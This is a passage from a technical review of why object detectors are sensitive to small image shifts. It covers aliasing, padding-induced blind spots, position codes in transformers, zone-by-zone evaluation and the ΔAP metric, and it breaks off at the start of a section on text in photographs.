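Training rewards a detector for changing its confidence abruptly between two nearly identical images. Manfredi and Wang note that a shift of one pixel can switch an anchor from a positive example, labeled as the object, to a negative one, labeled as background. Suppose the object and the anchor are both 16 × 16 pixels, and the IoU threshold for a positive example is 0.5. If the anchor lies 5 pixels to the side of the object, their IoU is 11/21 = 0.52 and the anchor is positive. At 6 pixels, the IoU is 10/22 = 0.45 and the anchor is negative.

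Cell boundaries are probably not the main cause, though. Manfredi and Wang added layers to CenterNet until its output grid was as fine as the input image, and its sensitivity to a one-pixel shift barely fell. They also had to change the weight of one training loss and the window for removing duplicates, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The added layers enlarge a feature map that earlier layers have already subsampled, so any aliasing from those earlier layers remains.

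After the head, a series of cut-offs determines which boxes the detector keeps. *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes these steps for two-stage detectors. The first stage scores the anchors at every position, keeps roughly the 6,000 best, and corrects their positions. Non-maximum suppression then reduces them to a set of proposals. The second stage classifies the proposals, and suppression runs again for each class with a fixed overlap threshold.

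Because suppression uses a fixed threshold, a small error in a box's position can remove a correct detection. Suppose two pedestrians each have a correct box 40 pixels wide and 80 tall, and the suppression threshold is an IoU of 0.5. If the boxes are 14 pixels apart horizontally, their IoU is 26/54 = 0.48 and both are kept. If aliasing moves one box a pixel closer, the IoU rises to 27/53 = 0.51 and suppression deletes the box with the lower confidence. The risk is highest in crowds, where correct boxes overlap.

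Labels can similarly flip when two classes have nearly equal confidences. Manfredi and Wang show a picture in which RetinaNet's label for the same animal changes between elephant and cow when the image shifts by at most one pixel.

Replacing suppression does not necessarily make a detector less sensitive to shifts. CenterNet keeps the local peaks in its map of object centres instead of comparing overlapping boxes, and it was the most sensitive of the three detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested. They suggest that this simpler rule may be worse at keeping the best box. CenterNet also had a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the rule.

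### Padding and blind spots

Aliasing errors repeat every few pixels, while errors from padding stay at fixed places in the frame. Most networks pad by filling in the missing values beyond the border with zeros.

A filter that sums three adjacent values in a row of ones gives 3 everywhere except at the two ends, where it gives 2 because one of the values is a padded zero. Applying the filter again, with the same padding, gives 5, 8, 9, 9 and so on from the left, so the border now affects two positions at each end. Each further layer carries the effect deeper into the image, and after a layer with a stride of two, each step inwards covers twice as many input pixels.

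In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a dangerous failure in a publicly available traffic-light detector to this effect. The detector used SSD, a one-stage design with anchors, on top of a small network called MobileNet, and was trained on a dataset of road scenes. In one frame of a driving sequence, it found a small but clearly visible traffic light with a high score. In the next frame, it missed the same light. The main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward.

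SSD uses a layer with 512 filters to find small objects. The filters' responses, averaged over test pictures of road scenes, contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. An input of zeros has no picture content, so any pattern in the output comes from the network itself. With this input, the first layer's output was constant, but in the second layer's output a border one pixel wide differed from the rest. The deviations grew thicker and more varied with depth, and from about the eighth layer they spread inwards as lines like those in the averages.

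The lines differed between the four sides because the padding did not affect each side equally. For example, a row of 8 values with one zero added at each end has 10 places. A filter of width 3 that moves two places at a time covers places 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9, so it uses the left zero but never reaches the right one. A row of 9 values has 11 places after padding, so the filter also covers places 9–11 and uses both zeros.

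For the padding to act evenly, the input of each such layer must therefore be one less than twice the length of its output. MobileNet and the ResNet classifiers have five of these layers, so the height and width of the picture must each equal 32a + 1 for some whole number a. A picture 225 pixels wide meets this condition (225 = 32 × 7 + 1), and its successive maps are 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 pixels wide. A picture of the usual training size, 224, is padded unevenly at all five layers. Camera pictures of 1280 × 720 pixels do not meet the condition in either direction, and the nearest larger size that does is 1281 × 737.

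The required input size depends on the network's design. VGG networks halve their feature maps with unpadded 2 × 2 pooling, so they need input sizes that are multiples of 32, such as 224.

Uneven padding also affects what the filters learn. During training on 224-pixel images, filters next to downsampling layers process padding zeros more often at the top and left than at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues found that some of these filters became asymmetric on average. Retraining on 225-pixel images, which contained no extra visual information, made them much more symmetric and raised the accuracy of all five classifiers tested by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

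In the traffic-light detector, the lines created a blind spot. SSD scores each of 45 × 80 anchor positions for "traffic light" and for "background". Even when the input was all zeros, a band of positions towards the top had raised background scores and lowered traffic-light scores. In a real scene with a clearly visible light inside this band, the detector gave the light a score of 7%, far below the cut-off for reporting it. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high again. They then plotted the scores for a set of test images, each with one light at a different location, and found that the detector failed exactly where the band lay.

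Finally, they replaced zero padding with symmetric padding, which fills the area beyond the border by mirroring the values just inside it. With a constant input, the padded values then equal their neighbours, so no line appears. The detector found lights in the former blind spot, and the score map became far more even. Weak periodic variation remained, which they attribute to SSD's anchors. The right and bottom edges also stayed difficult, because the image size still made the padding uneven. Retraining with symmetric padding raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 49.6% to 57.0%.

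This is unusually good evidence that the padding caused the blind spot. The lines appeared even with no scene, moving the light in and out of the band changed the light's score, and changing the padding removed the band. The full demonstration used only one detector, though Alsallakh and colleagues report similar problems in detectors of faces and masks. Where a blind spot falls depends on the learned filters and the size of the picture, so engineers would have to check each detector separately.

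Zero padding also reduces the influence of pixels near the edges of the frame. In a single 3 × 3 convolution, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs and a corner pixel to only four, and the difference grows with every layer. This helps to explain why detectors tend to struggle with small objects near the border, even when their feature maps contain no lines.

### Position codes in transformers

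Many newer detectors use transformers, networks that divide an image into pieces called tokens and let each token draw information from all the others. This operation, called attention, ignores the order of the tokens, so shuffling them only shuffles the results in the same way. A transformer therefore needs extra information about position, and the form of that information determines whether the network can be equivariant.

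An absolute code gives each position in the frame its own vector and adds it to the token there. Each token is then the sum of a content part and a position part, so when attention compares two tokens, the comparison splits into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position (Horn, Shridhar and colleagues, 2021, *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention*). When the image shifts, the content moves to new tokens but the position vectors stay where they were, so the terms that involve position change. A relative code depends only on the offset between the two tokens, so the comparison stays the same if both move together. Romero (2024) proves both results in *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases*. *REViT* (2026) adds that relative codes need more computation, because the network must compute them at every attention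 step instead of adding them once.

Horn and colleagues compared absolute and relative position codes in small classifiers trained on 32 × 32 pixel images with centred objects. With absolute codes, accuracy on images of trousers fell almost to zero when the trousers moved 3 pixels to the left. Two versions with relative codes still had about 80% and 45% accuracy after a shift of 8 pixels. For the handwritten digit 1, accuracy collapsed with absolute codes when the shift exceeded 5 pixels, but hardly changed with relative codes.

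Relative codes do not solve the problem on their own, because transformers usually form their tokens by cutting the image into square patches. Using patches of 16 × 16 pixels corresponds to a convolution with a stride of 16, so the image can align with the patches in 256 distinct ways. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that relative codes therefore preserve equivariance only for shifts by whole patches. A one-pixel shift moves the image by one sixteenth of a token and changes the contents of every patch. Most camera movements are also fractional shifts.

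Published classifications of layer normalisation and ordinary attention conflict because they consider different shifts. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) consider shifts by whole tokens and list both operations among the equivariant parts of a transformer. Michaeli and Soudry also consider shifts by fractions of a token, and list both among the parts that need changing. The theorems on normalisation are consistent with both classifications, because per-position layer normalisation is equivariant to whole-token shifts but not to fractional ones.

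Some transformers save computation by restricting attention to fixed windows. A shift then moves tokens across window boundaries, so a token draws on different neighbours. Ding and colleagues tested one such classifier, Twins, whose accuracy on unshifted images was 80.57%. Random shifts of up to 15 pixels lowered it to 79.90%, but it fell to 62.40% under shifts of a few pixels in what was probably their worst-case test, which uses the most harmful of 30 shifts. Gains on some images offset losses on others in the random-shift accuracy, as they can in average precision.

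DETR-type detectors depend on position in another way. DETR runs a convolutional backbone followed by a transformer. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), the transformer adds fixed position codes at every attention layer. It then turns each of a small, fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, into either one box with a class or the answer "no object". The queries are learned position codes. A convolutional detector computes a box relative to the cell that produced it, but DETR relies on these codes to locate the box in the whole frame, so it would not be equivariant even with a perfectly equivariant backbone.

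*Anchor DETR* (2021) found that each DETR query's predictions concentrate in particular areas of the image, which are large and loosely defined. An object that moves far enough may therefore be detected by a different query. The paper instead builds queries from the coordinates of anchor points, so that each query detects objects near its own point. This makes it clearer which query detects which objects, but the points remain fixed to the frame. DETR does avoid non-maximum suppression, which can delete the detection of a neighbouring pedestrian because its overlap threshold is fixed.

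How much these codes matter in practice is uncertain. There appears to be no published test that shifts whole images pixel by pixel and measures the effect on a DETR-type detector, and the three detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested were convolutional. Two studies give indirect evidence. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) compared detectors with similar overall scores and found that precision varied more between zones of the picture for DETR-type detectors than for one-stage detectors, but its comparison could not isolate the components responsible. Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within their scenes and included several DETR-type models, but moving an object changes its surroundings as well as its position. DETR's design rules out a guarantee of equivariance, but it does not show that DETR reacts more strongly to small shifts than convolutional detectors do.

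### Learned preferences for places

Padding and position codes let a network detect where something is in the frame, and regularities in the training data make that information useful. Manfredi and Wang give the examples that the sky is usually at the top of a picture and that a sofa stands on the floor. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* shows that convolutional layers can exploit such regularities because filters can detect the border and pass the information on. This may well raise a detector's average precision, since the test pictures usually have the same regularities.

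Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly cropped pictures only partly prevents this sensitivity to shifts, though developers often assume that it is enough because each object appears in many positions. They marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such data perfectly by becoming insensitive to small shifts of centred close-ups, while remaining sensitive to shifts of a terrier in the distance.

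To test this, they scored 1,000 pictures by how closely each resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, then shifted each picture by one pixel. The predicted class almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Object size also mattered. When they shrank pictures to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for pictures close to the size the network expected. If detectors behave in the same way, predictions for a distant pedestrian in an unusual place would be more likely to change than those for the average object in the test set. CenterNet's results fit this account, because it was the only one of Manfredi and Wang's three detectors trained with extensive random cropping and similar changes, yet it was the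 most sensitive.

Dependence on position can help a detector, because where an object lies is evidence about what it is. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore position may lower its accuracy on data with a strong photographer's bias. Horn and colleagues found such a drop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where their classifier reached 69.4% accuracy with absolute codes and 66.4% with the better of two relative versions. For a camera fixed to a car, an object's height in the frame is informative as long as the road is level and the camera keeps its angle, but relying on it could mislead the detector on a steep hill.

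Manfredi and Wang tried to measure how much photographer's bias contributes to shift sensitivity. They retrained the three detectors on DOTA, a collection of aerial images in which objects have no usual place in the frame, and repeated the one-pixel test. The gap between the best and worst AP50 fell from 5.1 to 4.8 points for RetinaNet, from 6.4 to 5.8 for Faster R-CNN and from 8.1 to 5.8 for CenterNet. They concluded that the bias is not a major factor. The kinds and sizes of objects also differ between the datasets, so the comparison cannot give the bias's exact share, but most of the sensitivity clearly remains without it.

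That conclusion holds only for small shifts. A one-pixel shift hardly changes where an object lies in the frame, so a detector strongly biased toward central objects could show almost no change in the test. Revealing this bias requires moving the object across the frame or comparing objects in different zones.

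## Scoring the same test set zone by zone

The easiest way to find out whether a detector favours the centre of the picture is to reuse the predictions it has already made on an ordinary test set. The tester sorts them by their position in the picture and computes AP separately for each zone. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this score zone precision (ZP), and *Zone Evaluation*, by the same group, extended the method.

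### Five zones and their variance

The usual version divides the image into four nested rectangular rings and a central rectangle. Each ring is a tenth of the image's width on the left and right, and a tenth of its height at the top and bottom. In a 640 × 480 pixel image, the outermost ring is 64 pixels wide at the sides and 48 pixels deep at the top and bottom, and the central rectangle measures 128 × 96 pixels. The outermost ring covers 36% of the area, since the rectangle inside it covers 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The other zones, going inwards, cover 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%.

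A box belongs to the zone that contains its centre. For each zone, the evaluation program ignores all labelled and predicted boxes whose centres lie elsewhere and computes AP in the usual way. The variance of the five scores, which is their average squared distance from their mean, then measures how uneven they are:

variance = Σ (ZPᵢ − mean ZP)² / 5.

The variance across the five zones means little without the scores themselves, because it is 0 both for a detector that performs equally well in every zone and for one that never finds anything. *Zone Evaluation* reports results for GFocal, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes at every cell of its feature maps.

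| Detector and test set | AP | Outermost ring (36%) | Second ring (28%) | Third ring (20%) | Fourth ring (12%) | Centre (4%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | 40.1 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 26.9 |
| GFocal, COCO | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| GFocal, PASCAL VOC | 52.2 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| GFocal, fruit | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
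| GFocal, safety helmets | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 3.0 |

DETR and GFocal tie on COCO's overall score, but DETR is better in the middle of the image and GFocal in the two outer rings, which make up 64% of the area. The variances exaggerate this contrast because they square the differences. At the border, DETR is only 1.3 points behind GFocal, while each detector scores at least 12 points lower there than in the centre. Small differences in variance are also unreliable. In the earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues reported a variance of 14.4 for GFocal on COCO, with the same overall AP of 40.1.

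The test set affects the variance more than the choice between these two detectors does. On PASCAL VOC, GFocal's score rises by almost 22 points from the border to the centre. That version has a small backbone, but with the same backbone as on COCO, the variance on VOC is still 41.5. On pictures of construction workers, the variance is only 3.0. Zheng and colleagues explain that heads and helmets tend to lie in the upper part of those pictures, so objects are not concentrated in the centre as usual.

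GFocal's accuracy on the helmet pictures does vary by position, despite the low variance between rings. When the researchers divided the pictures into five horizontal strips instead, the variance rose from 3.0 to 30.5, with a ZP of 52.8 in the second strip from the top and 36.6 in the bottom strip. A ring combines the top of the picture with the bottom and the left with the right, so opposite errors can cancel within it. For fruit, the variance instead fell from 56.2 with rings to 20.8 with horizontal strips. A low variance therefore applies only to the zones used, and a tester who cares about pedestrians entering from the left needs a zone at the left edge.

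### Why most zones score below the whole picture

DETR and GFocal both score below their overall AP (40.1 for DETR) in all four rings, although the rings cover 96% of the picture. Zheng and colleagues found a more striking effect on PASCAL VOC, where GFocal's AP fell from 51.9 to 46.7 when they left out the central 1% of the picture. They concluded that AP is "inflated" by performance in a small central area.

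Much of this follows from geometry. A box that spans more than 90% of the picture in both directions must have its centre in the middle 10% of both the width and the height, which is that central 1%. Leaving out that zone therefore removes every object that nearly fills the frame, and these are usually easy to detect. A box centred in the outermost ring must be narrower than a fifth of the picture's width or shorter than a fifth of its height to stay inside the frame. The ring can therefore hold only small, narrow or flat objects, or the visible parts of larger ones.

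The rule for assigning boxes to zones also lowers every zone's score, though it leaves the overall AP unchanged. Suppose a labelled box 200 pixels wide has its centre five pixels inside the central rectangle, and the predicted box lies 10 pixels further out. Their IoU is 190/210 = 0.90, so the overall evaluation accepts the prediction at nine of COCO's ten thresholds. In the zone evaluation, the label belongs to the centre and the prediction to the fourth ring, so the centre records a miss and the ring a false alarm. The central rectangle of a 640-pixel picture is 128 pixels wide, so a sideways error of 10 pixels would move the prediction out of the zone for about 8% of the positions an object could have there. A tester could avoid this by matching predictions with labels first and then giving each matched pair the zone of its label.

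Zheng and colleagues also proposed replacing AP with an average of the zone scores weighted by area. Sparse R-CNN, which like DETR starts from a small set of learned candidates, has an AP of 37.9 and the one-stage detector YOLOv5-s has 37.4, but both score 33.3 on the area-weighted average. This average estimates how well a detector would do if objects were spread evenly over the picture and their difficulty in each zone stayed the same. It is a useful correction for photographs whose objects cluster strongly near the center. For a camera on a car, it would give the sky as much weight as the road, so developers would do better to weight each zone by how dangerous it would be to miss an object there.

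### How strongly pictures favour the centre

Scores differ between zones, and so does the number of objects. Photographers usually put the thing they care about in the middle, and *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) notes that viewers add to the effect by looking there first. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) found that some successful programs for picking out the most eye-catching object in a picture implicitly favoured the centre, which substantially influenced their scores.

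Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, plotted the centres of all labelled objects in COCO as a heat map, which is bright in the middle and dark along the edges. *Zone Evaluation* contains similar maps for five datasets. The bias is harder to measure in datasets without boxes, because the objects' positions aren't labelled. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a way to do it. Researchers cropped and enlarged many sections of images from two difficult classification test sets, and accuracy was highest on the central section.

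*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes the same bias in a drone-detection dataset, where 70% of the objects lay in a very narrow area in the middle of the image. In real use, this distribution would occur only if most drones approached from far away along the camera's axis. The engineers considered the bias dangerous in the most important cases, when a drone enters the view from the side or tries to leave it, so they rebalanced the positions.

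*Zone Evaluation* divided VOC's images into an 11 × 11 grid and scored GFocal in each square. Squares with more objects tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation was above 0.45 at every IoU threshold, and the linear correlation was above 0.3. This moderate correlation doesn't show whether the detector is worse at the border because it was trained on fewer objects there, because those objects are harder to detect, or because the network processes the border differently.

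### Is it the object or its position?

Since border objects are smaller on average, the researchers first controlled for size. They sorted objects into bands by area, computed the zone scores within each band, and averaged the results over the bands. They tested GFocal, the multi-stage detector Cascade R-CNN, and Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR. The centre still scored more than 10 points above the outermost ring at every band width they tried. Size therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although the control does not distinguish whole objects from the visible parts of larger ones.

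They then tried to separate the effect of the objects from that of their positions. They cropped 14,976 objects from the VOC 2007 test images, scaled them to the same size, and placed them in a 3 × 3 grid on black 600 × 600 pixel images. If position were the cause of the gap, GFocal should have done best in the middle cell, but it did worst there.

Splitting the objects by their position in the original photographs changed the result. Objects from the central area (the middle half of the width and height) scored higher than objects from the border area in every cell of the grid. The same pattern appeared on COCO and on the fruit, face mask and helmet datasets. *Zone Evaluation* concludes that position hardly matters and that the gap comes from differences between the objects themselves, which it describes as imperceptible to humans.

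As further support, the researchers compared the detector's internal features. They ran the network on each whole picture, averaged the features inside each labelled box into a single vector, and computed the mean vector for each class, area and size band. Test objects in the centre and at the border each resembled training objects from the same area more than those from the other. This evidence is weaker than the grid because padding changes features near the edge whatever the object is, so part of the difference may come from position rather than from the objects themselves.

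The differences between central and border objects may be less mysterious than the paper suggests. The frame cuts off many border objects, and others are bystanders that the photographer did not focus on. Moving a crop of half a car to the middle of a black picture does not restore the missing half. The outer zones also contain more small objects, which become blurred when enlarged to the standard size. The paper lists blur, occlusion and border effects among the factors it could not examine, for lack of labels.

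Lenses can also cause differences between zones. *A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (Owor, Asamoah and colleagues, 2025) deals with images from wide-angle cameras above roads. These images are severely distorted near the boundary, so even an ideal detector could have a lower ZP in the outermost ring.

### What the grid could not detect

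The grid experiment is good evidence that border objects are harder to detect. Its evidence against an effect of position is much weaker, because it tested only nine positions, none of them near the edge. If each object sat in the middle of its cell, the closest centres were 100 pixels from the border. The outermost ring, where detectors score worst, is only 60 pixels wide in a 600-pixel image, so the experiment placed no object there.

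Each cell's score also combines more than a thousand objects, so gains and losses from small displacements can cancel out. A narrow blind spot, like the band in the traffic-light detector, would affect only the part of a cell that it crosses. The black background also removes the surroundings and any cues in them that depend on where the object is.

Other experiments did find an effect of position. Szabó and Horváth shifted COCO's test images with wraparound until a randomly chosen object touched the border, keeping all of that object's pixels in the frame. The mAP of a standard Mask R-CNN fell from 33.6 to 15.6. Some of that drop must come from the method, because wrapping an image creates a seam and can cut other objects in two. But when they trained the same network on images shifted this way, it scored 28.4 on the shifted test set and 31.7 on the original. The shifted images therefore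 still contained most of the information a detector needs, although the retrained network may have learned to handle seams as well as borders. The original network's confidence dropped as smaller objects approached the edge, but not for objects that filled more than a quarter of the image.

*Zone Evaluation* attributes this disagreement to sample size, since its own test used more than 14,000 objects and the earlier one shifted 100 images. However, the 100 images belong to the classifier part of Szabó and Horváth's study, and the detector's scores come from COCO. A simpler explanation is that they moved objects right up to the border and the grid did not. Both results can be correct if position matters little in the interior and a great deal in the last few dozen pixels before the border.

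Zheng and colleagues had themselves found evidence that position can matter. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they trained GFocal on VOC, discarding all objects whose centres lay in the left half of the picture. They also mirrored half of the training pictures at random, so the network still saw objects from both sides of the original photographs. The detector scored 28.9 on the left and 42.0 on the right. When they mirrored the test pictures, the objects from the left half moved to the right, and their score rose from 28.9 to 42.3. Mirroring changes an object's position but hardly changes its appearance, so position must have caused the difference of 13 points.

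No ordinary dataset is that one-sided, and the gap shrank when the left half had even a little influence on training. When each object on the left had one positive training example instead of none, while objects on the right kept their usual several, the scores were 42.8 and 44.5. Experiments in the later paper confirm that the strength of training in a zone matters. Reducing the number of anchors that counted as positive examples near the border made the border's scores fall further behind. Doing the same in the centre made the centre the weaker area instead.

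The test objects were the same in both cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the reversal. Szabó and Horváth found a related effect in a small network that outlined handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. After training with digits only in the central 30% of the width and height, the network's loss (its error measure) was about 16,000 times higher for digits near the edge, even though the digits were complete. After training with digits only near the edge, its loss in the centre was 1.9 times higher. With wrapped padding instead of zeros, the increase after central training almost disappeared.

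The central bias of photographs and the padding of the network therefore probably work together. A network with zero padding behaves differently at the border, and if it rarely sees objects there, it gets little practice in correcting for this. *Zone Evaluation* tried a wider kind of padding that treats all positions alike, but only in GFocal's head and not in its backbone. The variance fell from 16.9 to 12.4, but only because the centre's score fell more (from 43.8 to 41.2) than the outermost ring's (from 31.1 to 30.4), so a lower variance is not necessarily an improvement. The result does not rule out padding as a cause, since the backbone kept its zero padding.

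### A zone gap is not a failure of equivariance

An equivariant detector can have a large zone gap. If it finds 90% of complete objects and 50% of objects cut off by the frame, and half the objects in the outermost ring are cut off, its recall is 0.70 there and 0.90 in the centre. The detector is still perfectly equivariant under shifts that keep each object's visible part the same.

A detector can also have a low zone variance and still be sensitive to shifts. For example, a detector that finds an object only if its centre lies in an even-numbered column would find about half the objects in each zone, so its zone variance would be close to 0. But it would miss every one of those objects after a horizontal shift of one pixel. Zone scores don't normally show this, because each object in the test set appears in only one place.

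Zone scores are still useful for choosing a detector, because a pedestrian at the edge of the picture is in the same danger whether the detector misses them because of padding, blur or a lack of training examples. The cause matters when fixing the detector. If cut-off pedestrians are hard to detect, more training pictures of them may help, while a fault in the padding calls for a change in the network. To tell these causes apart, the tester has to hold the object constant and change its position. A later section covers training methods that rebalance the zones.

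### Newer detectors

The most recent detector in the table that accompanies the *Zone Evaluation* code is YOLOv8-s, from 2023, and there appear to be no published zone scores for detectors released in 2025 or 2026. YOLOv8-s performs less evenly across the image than the older YOLOv5-m, although their AP is nearly the same (44.9 against 45.2). Its score in the outermost ring is lower, 33.4 against 36.0, and the variance of its zone scores is nearly twice as high, 24.4 against 12.9.

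YOLOv8-s also weakens the general rule that one-stage detectors perform more evenly across zones than DETR-type ones, since its variance is higher than Deformable DETR's 23.2. The two YOLO models differ in size as well as generation, and one pair cannot establish a trend. Still, overall AP can evidently rise without better performance at the border.

The closest evidence on newer detectors comes from street scenes. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words, including Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. They used an image generator to replace the single labelled object in each of 179 road pictures with strange new objects, 20 per picture. When prompted with "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of the 3,539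 usable generated ones (16%).

Mütze's team then repeated the procedure with other generator settings. Some scenes almost always led to a miss whatever the generator put there, while most never did. They conclude that an object's location matters more than what it is. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the object's place in the frame, because each new object replaced the old one in the same position, and location here also includes the road surface, the lighting, the distance and the size of the object.

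Two studies from 2026 do isolate the effect of position, though not in ordinary object detectors. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* uses synthetic pictures with objects in different cells of a grid, and reports a bias towards the centre in CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. *ScreenHaystack* tests models that find a described button or icon on a computer screen. With the same icon on the same background, accuracy was lower in some regions than in others, and extra training with targets in the weaker regions reduced the problem. Neither result transfers directly to a detector in a car, but both show that position can matter even when the object is held constant.

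## Shifting whole images by a few pixels

A tester can shift the whole image by a pixel or more and run the detector again, which changes an object's position but not the object itself. Azulay and Weiss had already done this with classifiers. In 2020, Manfredi and Wang introduced the first such measure for complete detectors, from the input image to the final list of boxes. Their score, ΔAP, is the difference between the best and worst AP a detector can reach when each test image may be shifted by a few pixels.

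### How ΔAP works

A picture 640 pixels wide and 480 tall fits in a black frame of 641 × 481 pixels in four positions, against the left or right side and against the top or bottom. The four versions contain the same photograph, shifted by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. For a maximum shift of M pixels, the frame is M pixels wider and taller than the picture, which gives (M + 1)² positions.

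The black frame comes from Azulay and Weiss's tests of classifiers. At M = 1, it adds a border of one row and one column of pixels.

The detector runs on every version of every picture. The tester then picks one version of each picture to form a complete test set and computes its AP. ΔAP is the difference between the highest and lowest AP that such selections can give. Because the tester picks separately for each picture, a person the detector loses in one picture cannot cancel out a person it gains in another.

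COCO's validation set has 5,000 pictures. With four versions of each, there are 4^5,000 = 2^10,000 possible selections, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no computer can try them all. Nor can the tester optimise each picture on its own, because AP ranks the predictions from all pictures together. Suppose a test set has two pictures with one person in each, and each picture has two positions:

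| AP of the test set | Picture 2, first position: person found (0.8), false alarm (0.7) | Picture 2, second position: no boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, first position: person found (0.9) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Picture 1, second position: person found (0.6) | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The position of picture 1 affects AP only if picture 2 contributes its false alarm, which then ranks above the correct detection at 0.6.

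Manfredi and Wang therefore use a greedy search, which fixes the position of one picture at a time. To find the worst case, it computes the AP of the test set with the picture at each position, keeps the position with the lowest AP and moves on to the next picture. In the example, the AP starts at 1.00, falls to 0.83 when the search moves picture 1 to its second position, and falls to 0.50 when it moves picture 2 to its second position. The search for the best case keeps the position with the highest AP instead. In the example, that AP stays at 1.00, so ΔAP is 0.50, or 50 points.

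The search computes AP a total of K(M + 1)²N times for N pictures and K passes through them, which is 20,000 times per pass for COCO at M = 1. The detector has to process each of the 20,000 shifted pictures only once, since the tester can store its boxes. A greedy search may miss the true extremes because it never changes two pictures together, so the true gap is at least as large as the one it finds.

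### One pixel, then fifteen

With shifts of at most one pixel, ΔAP50 on COCO was 5.1 points for RetinaNet (one stage with anchors), 6.4 for Faster R-CNN (two stages) and 8.1 for CenterNet (one stage without anchors). These three detectors cover the main convolutional designs.

The AP50 of the unshifted images lay near the middle of the range. CenterNet could have scored about four points higher or lower on the same images, depending on a one-pixel difference in the position of each. An ordinary evaluation reports only a value near the middle, without the range around it. Neither extreme would occur by chance, but four points is more than many new detectors gain over their predecessors.

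On a subset of 100 pictures, Manfredi and Wang raised the maximum shift from 1 pixel to 15, which gave each picture 256 positions instead of 4, and the gap grew to 21.5 points. Some growth is inevitable, since a search over more positions finds more extreme ones. The small subset may also have widened the gap. Among 100 pictures, some of COCO's 80 classes appear only once or twice, and failing to detect the only toaster lowers the AP of that class from 1 to 0. Comparing 21.5 with the one-pixel figures for the full test set therefore overstates the effect of the extra 14 pixels by an unknown amount.

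### How much the best and worst cases exaggerate

A simple model shows what ΔAP does with unstable detections. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, each with one person. A detector finds 800 of these people at every position and never finds 100 of them. It finds each of the other 100 at about half of the positions, with no pattern. For simplicity, the model uses recall instead of AP and four positions, as at M = 1:

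| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall on the unshifted pictures | 0.85 |
| Best recall minus worst, with a position chosen for each picture | 0.894 − 0.806 = 8.8 points |
| Spread of recall when all pictures take the same position | about 1 point |
| Share of detections that survive a random one-pixel shift | 97% |
| Share of people found at all four positions | 81% |

All five numbers describe the same detector. A person whom the detector finds half the time has a 15 in 16 chance of being found at least once in four positions and the same chance of being missed at least once, so the best recall is high and the worst recall is low. These people, a tenth of the total, produce a gap of 8.8 points, about as large as CenterNet's.

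The unstable detections in this model are unrelated to position, and random variation in the detector's output would produce the same gap. ΔAP counts any variation between versions of a picture as sensitivity to shifts. Most detectors give identical output for identical input, but a new black border or slightly different resizing can also push a detection over a threshold. A useful control would be to run the same search on four unshifted copies of each picture with faint noise added. Only the part of ΔAP that exceeds the control's gap could be due to position.

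The worst selection also never occurs in a real test set. If each image lands on one of four positions at random and has only one worst position, the chance that all 5,000 images are at their worst is 1 in 2^10,000. A car's camera would produce results close to the average, so ΔAP is far too pessimistic for comparing detectors by their average reliability.

An average can hide failures that matter to a person crossing a road. In the model, the detector misses 194 of 1,000 people at one or more of four nearly identical positions, but the unshifted test records only 150 misses. That test counts the other 44 people as found, although the detector would miss them if the camera moved by a pixel. ΔAP was designed to expose this kind of failure.

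The model also helps explain why the gap grows between 1 and 15 pixels. With 256 positions, the detector would find nearly all the unstable people at least once and miss nearly all of them at least once, so the gap would rise from 8.8 points to a limit of 10. It can grow much further only if some objects fail at just a few positions. A person whom the detector misses at one position in 20 has a 19% chance of being missed at least once among four positions and is almost certain to be missed among 256. A larger M therefore exposes rare failures that a one-pixel test mostly overlooks, in addition to the effects of the small subset.

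ΔAP is also limited because its search chooses positions by AP50. That choice is sensible, because Borji showed that a one-pixel error in the boxes barely lowers AP50 but lowers mAP considerably. However, if a tester then computes mAP for the same two selections, the gap between them is not necessarily the widest possible. For example, a shift that recovers a missed person but places several other boxes a pixel off raises AP50 and may lower AP at strict thresholds. The gap in mAP can therefore look small beside the gap in AP50.

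ΔAP is also a single number, so the tester can't tell from it whether a value of 8.1 comes from distant pedestrians scattered over the whole picture or from a narrow band near the top. It also requires labels for every picture, so the tester can't use the large quantities of unlabelled recordings that a fleet of cars collects.

### The same test for text in photographs

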